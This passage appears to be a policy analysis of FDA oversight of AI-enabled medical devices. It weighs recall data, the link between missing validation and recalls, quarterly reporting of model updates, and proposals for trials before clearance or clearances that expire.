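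Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events over six years. About 82% involved problems in acquiring the data that the AI needed, and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. The second figure may understate algorithm failures, because a wrong risk estimate looks just like a right one, whereas a blurred scan is obvious to the person looking at it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* points out that even when staff notice a problem, they may not connect it with the device or know how to report it. Babic and colleagues add that doctors may ignore a merely useless model without reporting it.

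The main proposal is for manufacturers to tell the FDA every quarter if they have significantly updated a model's training data or substantially changed the conditions in which it is used. Ideally, they would also report results for different groups of patients. Manufacturers would have some freedom to decide what counts as substantial, but a dated public list of training-data changes would still let a hospital check whether its problems began with an update. Recall records and event reports do not reliably allow this now.

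### Trials before clearance and clearances that expire

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require a prospective evaluation on patients before it clears an AI device, or issue time-limited clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming evidence. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, suggested to MedTech Dive that the agency might revoke a clearance after five years if a device had no public clinical data, no validation after release and no proof that it works in practice.

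The association between missing validation and recalls may reflect the kind of company involved. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recall events and almost 99% of recalled units. They had about ten times as many recall events per device as other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly. It is at least as plausible that larger companies have more customers to discover faults and more staff to file recalls, in which case a company may have no recalls because it never looked for problems.

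This objection only partly succeeds, because Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether a company was publicly traded and still found an odds ratio of 2.8. But they did not adjust for the number of units in use, and being listed is a crude measure of size.

Hardware faults are the more worrying alternative explanation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists recalls for low battery life and for a faulty lock that prevented scanning, which no clinical study of the AI would have prevented. Three-quarters of the recalls in that study involved software, but testing a model's accuracy would not necessarily reveal software faults such as sending one patient's scan to another.

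Lee and colleagues could also see only the validation that companies had made public, so some devices they classed as unvalidated may have had unpublished tests. Another study, *PROACTIVE-AI*, found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the most useful predictor of recalls. But it used Lee and colleagues' dataset, so it adds little independent support.

Even if clinical studies do reduce the risk of recall, the benefit may be modest. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware and has no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 4.9% chance of recall in the first year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. That would be about 12 fewer recalls per 1,000 devices, but the uncertainty around both estimates is much larger than the difference between them.

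Testing a medical device on patients before clearance has benefits unrelated to recalls, but it is weak protection against harmful updates because it covers only the first version. If the company retrains its model every quarter, patients two years later will be using the eighth update. A trial at hospitals like those that supplied the training data would also reveal little about performance elsewhere.

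An expiring clearance fits the problem better, since the company has to produce evidence again after the model and its patients have changed. But five years is a long time to wait. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the devices that companies recall within five years are recalled in the first year. Under Dai's version, a company might also qualify with old data, or with good results from one favourable hospital. The rule would be much more useful if the evidence had to cover the version currently in use and include separate results for hospitals that supplied no training data.

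Such a rule would be hardest on companies that have few customers or make devices for rare diseases, because they might not find enough patients before the deadline. If a clearance lapsed for this reason, hospitals could lose a model that worked. The FDA could reduce this risk by extending the deadline for companies still collecting data and, in the meantime, limiting the device to the kinds of patients and hospitals for which there is already evidence.
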